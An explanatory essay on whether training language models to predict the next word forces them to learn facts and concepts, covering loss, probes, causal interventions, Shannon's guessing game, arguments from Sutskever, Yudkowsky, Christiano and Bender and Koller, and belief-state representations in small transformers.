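# Why predicting the next word might force language models to learn about the world, and how to test for it

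## Next-word prediction and what it means for a model to know something

A large language model is a computer program that, given the start of a text, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write by picking a word at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the program through an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it until it predicts the next word well. Developers do not type in facts, but most such models will still continue "In 1998, the president of the United States was" with "Bill Clinton".

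Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, a set of lectures for physicists and mathematicians, describes opinions ranging from the belief that language models merely rearrange sentences from their training text to the belief that they learn sophisticated models of the world. To test either belief, we need to know what training rewards and what would count as a model knowing, for example, that Clinton was president in 1998.

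### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Douglas gives the example of "supersymmetrization", which splits into "super", "symmetry" and "ization", pieces that appear in many other words. "Clinton" might be one token or two, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Next-word prediction means training a model to give high probability to the token that comes next. An explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure as guessing, checking and updating. Given "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training program compares this guess with the true next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make "had" a little more probable after "Mary". It then repeats the process with "Mary had", and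 so on through the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

Masked prediction does the same for a token that the training program has blanked out. In "President [blank] visited China in 1998", a masked model can use the year to fill the blank, whereas a next-word model has only "President" as input at that point and must spread its probability over everyone who might plausibly follow. Google's BERT (2018) used masking and benefited from having context on both sides of the blank. But generating text from such a model is awkward, Douglas notes, and the next-word approach of OpenAI's GPT series won out.

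The penalty for a bad guess is the loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose the text reads "In 1998, the president of the United States was Bill Clinton" and the model has got as far as "Bill". If it gives "Clinton" a probability of 1/2, the loss on that token is 1 bit. At 1/8 the loss is 3 bits, and certainty would cost nothing. Other names matter only through the probability they take away from Clinton. Training lowers the average over all N tokens of the text:

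loss = −(1/N) × the sum over all tokens of log₂ P(token | everything before it)

Published figures often use the natural logarithm instead, and dividing them by 0.693 converts them to bits. Raschka (2026) uses natural logarithms in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* when he works through the calculation for the sentence "I really like chocolate". Many authors also report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Douglas put the best models of 2023 at a perplexity of about 20, or 4.3 bits, which means they were on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words.

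This average depends on the tokenizer. If "Clinton" is two tokens, and the model gives "Clin" a probability of 1/8 and is then certain of "ton", the total loss for the name is still 3 bits, but the average falls to 1.5 bits per token for the same prediction. The average also reveals very little about whether a model knows any single fact. A model that gives "Clinton" a probability of 1/2 has a loss 2 bits lower on that token than a model that gives it 1/8, but if that is the only token in a thousand-token article that depends on the fact, their average losses differ by 0.002 bits. A falling loss curve therefore doesn't show which facts a model has learned.

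### How information moves inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020), and revises the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first lets each position take in information from the positions before it. The network computes a weight for each earlier token from the two vectors involved, then adds up the earlier vectors in those proportions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, so one can pick up a year while another picks up a country. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the token's existing vector, and the running total that passes up through the layers is called the residual stream. Given the text "In 1998, the president of the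 United States was", the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last one, "was". The prediction can be right only if attention has carried information about the year, the office and the country to that position, directly or through the tokens in between. After the last layer, the model scores that vector against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. All the numbers the network computes while reading a text are called its activations.

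Researchers have two basic tools for studying a model's activations. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a piece of information, such as a year or a name, from the activations. If the probe works on new texts, and the researcher has ruled out that the probe itself learned the answer, then the activations carried the information in an easily extracted form.

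A causal intervention changes activations while the model is running, for instance by deleting some of them or by copying in activations the model produced on another text. The researcher first predicts how the output should change if the model uses the information in question, then checks whether the output changes that way.

### Base models and post-training

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. According to CSET's explainer, a base model will not reliably follow instructions. After "Who was the US president in 1998?" it may produce "Bill Clinton", but it may just as easily produce another quiz question, because quiz questions on the internet often come in lists. Developers turn base models into assistants and reasoning models through post-training, either by training them on example answers or, in reinforcement learning, by rewarding good results.

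Post-training accounts for a large part of what today's strongest systems can do. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss from prediction training but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the same data from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed tokenizers along the way and tested on only a small sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that since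 early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, corrects for the tokenizer problem. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using text newer than any of them. With loss held fixed, a general capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the improvement came from something other than better prediction.

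Researchers have not settled whether post-training puts anything new into a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that other methods are mostly "harnessing" what prediction has produced (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Raschka similarly describes prediction as supplying the knowledge and post-training as giving access to it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the best evidence for this view, which is that base models often catch up with their post-trained versions when given many tries at a problem. That evidence needs careful interpretation when there are few possible answers, because random guessing can also succeed. For example, forty-five people have been US president, and a program that names one of them at random has about an 89 percent chance of naming Clinton at least once in a hundred tries.

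On the other side, Qu cites experiments in which a model could carry out two operations separately but not one after the other until reinforcement learning taught it to combine them. Similarly, a base model might be able to give the year Google was founded, 1998, and name the president in 1998, but not say who was president when Google was founded. In Qu's own experiments on three small models, however, rewards could not teach a model to combine skills it already had if it never produced a complete solution during training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the kind of post-training does not determine whether a capability was created or elicited, since rewards, too, may only make an existing behaviour more frequent.

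Claims about what prediction alone teaches have to be tested on base models, which have been trained only to predict text. When a chatbot names Clinton, it may have learned the fact from prediction training or from an example answer that somebody wrote later. When it works out a harder question, it may have learned the method from training with rewards. The loss is a suitable measurement because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

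### Four things "the model knows" can mean

Researchers use the word "know" loosely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, set the technical literature beside five definitions from philosophy and found that most of it settles for less than any of them. Philosophers commonly require a justification, or at least that a belief fit with the believer's other beliefs. On the second requirement, a model that knows Clinton was president in 1998 must also accept what follows from it, such as that George W. Bush was not, and must not contradict it elsewhere. Experimenters rarely check this. It is safer to say which test a model has passed, and there are four that matter here:

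1. Prediction: the model gives "Clinton" high probability in a sentence where that is the right continuation.
2. Answering: it names Clinton when someone asks who was president in 1998.
3. Readability: a probe can recover "Clinton" from the model's activations.
4. Use: changing what the activations carry about the president in 1998 changes what the model says.

Prediction is the closest to what training rewards, and much research equates it with knowledge. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as having mastered a fact if it fills the blank in a sentence like "The president of the United States in 2024 is __". One difficulty is deciding how high the probability of the right answer must be, because other words can also fit. After "In 1998, the president of the United States was", the next word could well be "impeached", since the House of Representatives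 impeached Clinton that December, and a model that gives some probability to that word is no worse informed. Fierro and colleagues therefore define belief as high confidence in one answer relative to its rivals, such as Clinton relative to Bush or Reagan. A model's answer can also change with the wording. They give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answers Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

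A model can also give the right word a high probability for the wrong reason. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a masked model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. Its developers put the names of presidents from 1969 to 2008 into the sentence "XXX is a United States [blank]" and checked whether "president" was among the model's two most likely words. It was for the presidents of the training period, but not for those who took office outside it, except George W. Bush. He became president in 2001, but the model ranked "president" highly because his name is nearly the same as that of his father, who was president from 1989 to 1993.

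Users care about a model's answers, and those depend on how the question is asked. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) asked four chat models who the U.S. president was in a given year, and all four got every answer right. The models were then told to play historical figures who had died between 1890 and 1993, and were asked about the thirty years before and after each death. In these roles, the small Llama model got only 92 percent right of the questions it did not decline to answer. Its parameters had not changed, so the lower score cannot mean that it had lost the facts. Some refusals were also poor evidence of ignorance. One model playing Marie Curie said it did not know who the 46th president was, then said that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden. Probabilities and stated answers can also differ in the other direction, as with the base model that replies to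 a question with another question.

A probe reads a model's activations, so the model does not have to answer a question. Bai and colleagues trained probes on the Llama model's activations to tell whether a historical figure was dead. The probes were right almost every time when the prompt asked for information about the figure, and about 85 percent of the time when it told the model to play the figure. How accurately a probe can read a fact therefore depends on the prompt. A probe's result is also stronger evidence of knowledge if the text does not contain the answer. Recovering "1998" from a sentence that contains it shows little, but recovering "Clinton" from the same sentence would mean that the network had supplied the name. Even then, the name might be in the activations without affecting the output.

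Use is the most demanding of the four. It is close to the account in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), which borrows the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge and requires an internal structure that causes, and so explains, the behaviour. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for such structures by switching off single attention heads. In the model Phi-3-mini, disabling one head cut the average probability of the right answer from 35.4 to 26.0 percent for facts that change with the year, and left it about the same for facts that do not. In another model, the same method was tried on the prompt "In XXXX, the president of South Korea was", with a year filled in, and probability shifted towards the presidents of other years. Both were chat models, which are trained further after learning to predict the next word, so the results leave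 open how much of this structure came from prediction alone.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four models, three of them base models. They ran pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and the same prompt with 2020. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name from one run into the other. This made the answer for the copied year more likely and the answer for the prompt's year less likely, with little effect on the answers for other years. To test whether the copied activations carried only the year, they estimated a general shift for each year from other subjects and applied that instead. It reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the effect came from information specific to the subject at that date.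 The corresponding test in the presidential case is to copy the state from a 1998 prompt into a 2004 prompt and check whether the answer changes from "Bush" to "Clinton". Niwa and colleagues kept only facts that the models already got right, so their result concerns how models use the facts they know, not how many they know.

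## The argument that predicting words requires concepts

There is also an argument, independent of any experiment, that a model trained to predict text should pick up knowledge of this kind. It starts from sentences with a blank at the end:

- A date: "President Clinton took the oath of office for the second time today, January 20, ___"
- An office-holder: "In 1998, the president of the United States was ___"
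- A sum: "347 + 285 = ___"
- A sequence: "4, 7, 10, 13, ___"

The missing words are 1997, Bill Clinton, 632 and 16, and none of them appears earlier in its sentence. A predictor can supply them if it has the right concept, meaning here a piece of information or a method that it can use again in many different texts. The concepts in these cases are a calendar of events, a list of presidents with their terms, addition, and the rule "add three". The argument then runs as follows:

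1. Training lowers the loss, and a model lowers its loss on a blank by giving the true token more probability.
2. In many blanks, the true token depends on something that the preceding text does not state.
3. Such blanks come in far more combinations than any training text contains, so a model cannot fill them all by remembering sentences it has seen.
4. A model with the right concept can fill the blanks it has seen and also those it has not.
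5. Training a model to predict text therefore pushes it towards having the concepts.

Premise 3 applies differently to facts and to methods. No rule produces the name "Clinton", so a model has to learn it from some text. Once it has stored the dates of Clinton's presidency, it can use them in sentences nobody has written before, such as one about who was president when *Titanic* won its Oscars. A model that has learned the method for the sum can work out the answer without having seen it anywhere.

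### From a guessing game to language models

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied this kind of prediction in people. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and he gave the correct letter after each mistake. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right. Part of the passage described "a small oblong reading lamp" in a dim room, and once the subject had the letters "rea", they guessed the rest of "reading" and all of "lamp" without an error. Shannon attributed such results to familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar. The subject may also have drawn on knowledge of what people use in dim rooms, or may simply have known the phrase "reading lamp". We can't tell which from a correct guess, and the same problem arises with language models.

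The guesses improved with more context. Someone who sees no preceding letters does best by guessing a space, which is right 18 percent of the time. With 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon estimated from these scores that a reader with that much context faces between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per letter, compared with about 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

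Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replayed Shannon's game with language models and noted that developers now essentially train models to do well at it. Shannon thought the benefit of more context levelled off at around 100 letters. For ordinary web text, the models' loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, so text from several pages back was still improving their predictions. Scheibner and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that the whole text shares a latent variable, such as the year of writing, which a predictor estimates more precisely as it reads. They add that if this were the whole explanation, a reader who knew the latent variable would have less than half a bit of uncertainty left per character.

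*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) applied the idea to training. The paper introduced GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on about eight million web pages. Radford and colleagues noticed that web pages are full of tasks that come with their solutions. On one page, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". To predict that last word, a model has to translate. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn such tasks "in order to better predict them". They explained that this is possible in principle because prediction training penalises a model for errors in every token, including the translations that a developer would use to train it specially to translate. A perfect predictor of the whole text would therefore translate as well as the text does. GPT-2 was far from perfect, but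 when given a passage and questions about it, it matched or beat three of four systems that had learned from over 127,000 example answers.

Jason Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, lists tasks involved in next-word prediction. "The capital of Denmark is" tests knowledge of the world, "3 + 8 + 4 =" tests arithmetic, and a review that begins "I was laughing the entire time, the movie was" tests whether the model can recognise an opinion. Wei (2024), in the slides *Intuitions on Language Models*, ends a similar list with "millions more". He also warns that these examples are tidier than real text. In the sentence "A transformer is a deep learning architecture, initially proposed in 2017, that relies", predicting "2017" requires knowing a fact and predicting "that" requires knowing grammar, but "relies" may be impossible to predict because the sentence could have continued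 in so many other ways.

The best-known example comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a March 2023 conversation recorded in Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal, and the text stops just before the name. To predict the next word, a reader has to solve the crime. Sutskever concluded more generally that a model that predicts text accurately enough learns a representation of the process that produced the text, because text is "a projection of the world".

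Later that year, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. Imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" only had to multiply, but a predictor that has read as far as "8,633 =" has to find the factors. Similarly, scientists write down what their experiment showed, while a predictor has to work out what it would show. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to an interview with a physics professor. To predict a new answer, a model has to anticipate how the professor will understand the question, what they know and how they will use that knowledge. Yudkowsky wanted to refute the belief that a model trained on human writing cannot become more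 capable than the writers. He did not expect GPT-4 to factor large numbers.

### Three different claims

People who make the argument often run three claims together. In the case of the sum, they are:

- Behaviour: an ideal predictor, one with the lowest expected loss the data allow, fills the blank as if it could add.
- Encoding: an ideal predictor has something inside it that corresponds to addition.
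- Learning: a real network trained on text will learn to add.

The behaviour claim follows from the definition of the loss. Expected loss is lowest when the model gives each token its true probability of coming next. If 99 percent of the people who write "347 + 285 =" continue with 632, the ideal predictor gives 632 a probability of 99 percent. The claim requires only that the correct sum influences what people write and that the predictor has enough evidence to work out the sum.

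Premise 3, however, holds only for text that is new to the model. A model that had memorised its training text word for word would have almost no loss on that text and would need no concepts. In practice, developers train a model on most of its text once or a few times, so much of the text it predicts during training is new to it.

An ideal predictor also follows what people write when they are wrong, so better prediction brings a model closer to the truth only where the text is true. In *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, the blogger Beren (2025) contrasts "5 + 4=", where the best prediction is the correct answer, 9, with a text that begins "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even if a model could somehow produce the solution, that would be the wrong prediction, because people who write those words today go on to say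 that nobody has one.

The encoding claim also assumes that the predictor is much smaller than the list of cases it handles. Without that assumption, correct answers don't show that the predictor contains a method of addition. Shannon observed that his human guesser could be replaced by a complete list of the best guess after every possible run of preceding letters. Such a list predicts as well as anything can from that many letters, but it has a separate entry for every sum instead of a way to add. With 100 letters of context, it would need 27 to the power of 100 entries, or about 10 to the power of 143, so no real predictor could work this way.

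A weaker version of the claim holds for a predictor of any size. One can prove that an ideal predictor must distinguish between any two texts that call for different continuations. If the year changes what comes next, the predictor must contain some information about the year. The proof does not guarantee that this information is in a form that a person would recognise or a linear probe could read.

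The learning claim depends on the most conditions. The network must be large enough to hold the concept, the text must contain enough examples, and training must find the concept instead of settling for a shortcut. Radford and colleagues wrote that the open problem was whether training could reach the perfect predictor in practice, and in early experiments their models learned tasks from plain text much more slowly than from direct training. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, Gwern argued that a model could not answer every possible trick question without understanding. *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts this but replies that a result about the limit does not show when a real model will get close to it. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, notes that the prediction objective requires keeping all the useful information in the data, but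 that a model can still memorise and use surface patterns. Experiments have since found trained networks that do this.

The same distinction counts against people who dismiss language models as mere next-word predictors, because knowing what a system was trained to do does not tell us what it contains after training. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that humans are predictors of sensations on the same level that language models are predictors of words.

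### How much a concept is worth

How strongly training pushes a model towards a concept depends on how much the concept reduces the model's loss. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of them to add. Suppose the training text contains 100,000 of these sums with their answers. A model that stores them as a table can answer those, but not the other 710,000. If all pairs are equally common, the best it can do on a new pair is to give each total a probability equal to its frequency, for an average loss of about 10.5 bits. A model that can add has almost no loss on any of the 810,000 pairs.

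But a model can also use shortcuts that fall between a table and full addition. The hundreds digits of 347 and 285 put the total between 500 and 698, which on average removes 3.2 of the 10.5 bits of uncertainty. The last digits, 7 and 5, mean that the total ends in 2, which removes another 3.3. The remaining 4 bits come from the tens digits. A model that already uses both shortcuts therefore gains 4 bits per sum by learning to add properly, instead of 10.5. So shortcuts produce wrong answers and also reduce what the model gains by learning the real method.

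Most concepts also come up rarely. If a concept saves 10 bits once in every million tokens, it lowers the average loss by

10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 bits per token.

By comparison, a slightly better sense of where commas go might save a tenth of a bit on one token in twenty. That would lower the average loss by 0.005 bits, 500 times as much as the sums do, so commas influence training far more. In a small network, common patterns may use up the capacity, so the network may learn rare concepts late or never. Sutskever's detective novel has the same problem. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime saves 3 bits, once in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens. A model could also get part of that saving from knowing that the murderer in such books is seldom the first person the police arrest.

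Even rare blanks give a model many chances to learn, because the training text is so large. According to Scheibner and colleagues, Meta trained its small model Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. In that much text, a blank that comes up once in a million tokens would occur nine million times, though each occurrence has little effect on the average. A concept can also improve predictions in many places. For example, the year in which someone wrote a text affects the names, prices and technology in it. If knowing the year saved only a hundredth of a bit on the average token, it would still help a thousand times as much as knowing the sum that comes up once in a million. By this reasoning, we should expect models to learn to estimate when a text was written well before they can reliably add three-digit numbers.

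Observations of training fit this picture. Wei describes overall loss as a weighted average over a huge number of tasks. When the loss falls from 4 to 3, grammar may not improve at all, because the model had already mastered it, while arithmetic improves a great deal. He reports that, of about 200 tasks, some improve smoothly as models grow, some do not improve, and some improve suddenly. Scheibner and colleagues followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, but it learned to use distant context much more slowly.

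### Does text contain enough about the world?

This argument assumes that text reflects the things its concepts are about. In *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, William Benzon objects that Sutskever confuses the structure of people's thoughts with the structure of the world. People observe the world, form ideas about it and put those ideas into words. Benzon argues that a model that sees only the words may approximate the ideas but has no access to what they are about. He also points out that writers contradict one another in ways nobody can reconcile, as flat-earthers and astronomers do.

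One reply is that a lot of writing records events the writer did not choose. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor's notes on a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and then develops a fever. The doctor only has to write down the fever when it appears, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict it. A theory of what doctors think would be less useful, because the doctor did not know the fever was coming either. Sutskever's own example is that models that had never seen an image could still tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. He thinks information about the visible world gradually gets into text, and a model that reads trillions of words can learn a lot from it. People hear only about a billion words in a lifetime, so they depend much more on their eyes.

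Contradictions between writers are less of a problem than they seem. In November 1948 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* wrongly announced that Thomas Dewey had defeated Harry Truman. A model best predicts later articles about that front page if it has learned both the election result and the newspaper's mistake. It is harder to learn the truth when all the writers share an error, or when nobody wrote down the evidence that would settle a question. Beren stresses that many causes can be consistent with the same text. A scientist can run an experiment to choose between them, but a model in training has only the text it is given. This limit hardly matters for presidents, dates and sums, which people record constantly and mostly get right, but it matters much more for something like the motives of a person who never explained them.

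Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a more radical objection. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and something outside language, which is what the speaker wants to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on language, or "form", has nothing to connect it to, so it cannot learn meaning from any amount of text.

In their illustration, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only send something vague like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has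 only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and cannot help her.

Bender and Koller tried similar requests on GPT-2, whose advice about the bear was useless. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced eight, and they suggested that no model trained only on text could solve the problem. This was wrong, since larger base models have learned to add, but the definition of meaning does not depend on it. The argument from prediction implies only that the octopus would complete the sentence about 1998 with "Bill Clinton". Even if it always did, by that definition it would not know what the name means if it could not pick Clinton out of a group of people.

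The main disagreement is about new situations. Bender and Koller say that people always have new things to communicate, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Premise 3 uses the same observation to support the opposite conclusion, that a good predictor must have something more general than a table, because no table could be large enough. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the text contains enough evidence to find the general rule. The octopus had only two people's messages, mostly small talk. A model trained on the web is also trained on text about how rope stretches, how to build catapults and what hikers do when they meet a bear.

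Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text makes no difference in principle. They argue that a model trained only on computer programs could not learn to run them. But they concede that programs often come with tests that give the expected output for a given input, and that a suitably equipped learner could get some of the meaning from those tests. Similarly, "347 + 285 = 632" contains both the problem and its result. Their objection is therefore weakest for sums and number sequences, because the text contains all the numbers that the rule relates.

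### Copying the steps of human reasoning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that human ability doesn't limit how good a model can get at prediction, but doubted that this tells us much about the models people will build. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by predicting it. Suppose we want to know how a news story will turn out. We can ask the model to predict the outcome directly, or to predict the notes of a person who reasons about the story step by step and reaches a conclusion. If the second way gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps of reasoning that people have written down.

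The sum 347 + 285 shows how prediction could reward such copying first. Schoolbooks work through it from the right: 7 plus 5 is 12, write 2 and carry 1, and so on. To predict each step, a model needs only the 100 possible sums of two digits and the rule for carrying. To predict 632 immediately after the equals sign, it has to do the whole calculation internally before it produces the first token. Wei makes the same distinction between tokens that are hard to guess and tokens that are hard to compute, and recommends letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A model that adds correctly only when it writes out the steps has learned a procedure that people use, but its answer depends as much on the intermediate results it wrote down as on anything it computed internally.

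Christiano also questioned whether the difficulty of perfect prediction is informative. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program could win a third of its games by choosing at random, without starting to break it. Similarly, a model can predict text much better than chance without solving the hardest problems in it. Yudkowsky's argument rules out a ceiling on what prediction can teach, but it does not establish how much a particular model has learned. Christiano concluded that this would remain an empirical question, because he expected AI to transform the world well before any model came close to perfect prediction.

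## What a perfect predictor would have to keep track of

No model predicts text perfectly, but researchers can work out what a perfect predictor would have to remember about the text it has read. It would need a belief state, which is a set of probabilities for the unstated facts that shape the text. The mathematics shows which texts it must distinguish and which it can treat alike, so experimenters know what to look for inside a network.

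### Guessing the year from one word

Suppose someone wrote an undated American text in either 1995 or 2005, with equal chance. At some point comes a word that has probability 0.02 of being "dial-up" if the year is 1995, and 0.005 if it is 2005. The word turns out to be "dial-up". Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each year by the probability of the word in that year, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

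P(1995 | "dial-up") = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.8

The belief has moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. If the text later names the current president, the name will be Clinton in 1995 and Bush in 2005. An ideal predictor averages the predictions for the two years, weighted by its belief, and so gives "Clinton" a probability of 0.8. Without the clue, the expected loss on the name would be 1 bit. With it, the expected loss is

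0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits.

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1 and lower the expected loss to 0.32 bits. If the word had been anything other than "dial-up", the probability of 1995 would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.496. Most words are evidence this weak, so a reader has to combine many of them.

A real predictor can miss the 0.28-bit saving in two ways. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) divides a predictor's excess loss into information missing from its internal state and errors in how its output stage uses the information that state contains. One network might lose the information about "dial-up", while another retains it but still gives each president a probability of 0.5. Both have an expected loss of 1 bit on the name, so we can only tell them apart by looking inside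 them.

### Processes with hidden states

The year stays fixed throughout a text, but other hidden facts change, such as which character is speaking. A hidden Markov model can describe both kinds of fact. The model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

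For each token x, a table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Let η be the observer's belief state, written as a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After the token x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. The dial-up calculation is a simple case. There are two hidden states, and because the year never changes, the table for "dial-up" has 0.02 and 0.005 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

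Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that any collection of token sequences can be described this way if the number of hidden states may be infinite. They illustrate the formula with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3.

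Suppose the first digit is a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, which is half as likely. The observer should therefore assign probability 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second digit is also a 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random digit. From then on, the observer always knows the position in the cycle.

The process has three states, but an observer who starts out not knowing the current state can pass through seven belief states, four of them uncertain. To predict the digits, the observer therefore needs a copy of the machine that produces them and also has to work out which state the machine is in.

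### Which contexts can share a state

The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "01" and "10", but what comes after that can differ. After "01", the next digit is the random one and the digit after that is always 0, so "010" must continue with 0. But "100" must continue with 1.

Suppose a predictor is in the same internal state after "01" as after "10", and sees only new digits from then on. If a 0 arrives next, it must make the same prediction in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. By the same reasoning, a perfect predictor of this kind must be in different states after any two contexts that imply different futures, even if they imply the same prediction for the next token.

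By contrast, "11" and "010" both leave the observer certain that the fixed 0 comes next. Every continuation has the same probability after "11" as after "010", so a predictor can forget which one it saw without predicting any worse.

Physicists developed a theory of such groupings, called computational mechanics, to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. They call a group of pasts that lead to the same prediction a causal state (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025). Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that causal states are the smallest representation that allows accurate prediction. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* shows that any other set of states that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, so a perfect predictor can remember more than it needs to but cannot merge two causal states.

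The argument applies most directly to a predictor that can access the past only through its current state. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle infer the year from "dial-up" only when the text reaches "President". Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implications for transformers are much less obvious, which is why they ran experiments.

### Belief states in small transformers

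Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief state for this process is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the possible belief states form a fractal. The network was trained only to predict the next token and was never given the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression from the final layer's activations, 64 numbers at each token, to the belief states given by the formula, and the regression's output reproduced the fractal.

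They also checked that the regression had not created the pattern. The regression worked about as well when they fitted it on 20 percent of the contexts and tested it on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, it placed every context at the centre of the triangle.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's activations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), which suggests that the network tracked more than the next token. No single layer held the whole belief state, but the layers together did. This makes sense because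 the last layer needs only the distinctions that affect the next token.

These experiments show that the beliefs can be read from the network, but not that the network uses them to make predictions. They also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs in anything like the way the formula does. A network can predict perfectly without storing beliefs in a form that linear regression can recover. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that does this for the second process. The finding that the trained networks did store beliefs in that form is therefore about training and does not follow from the theorem.

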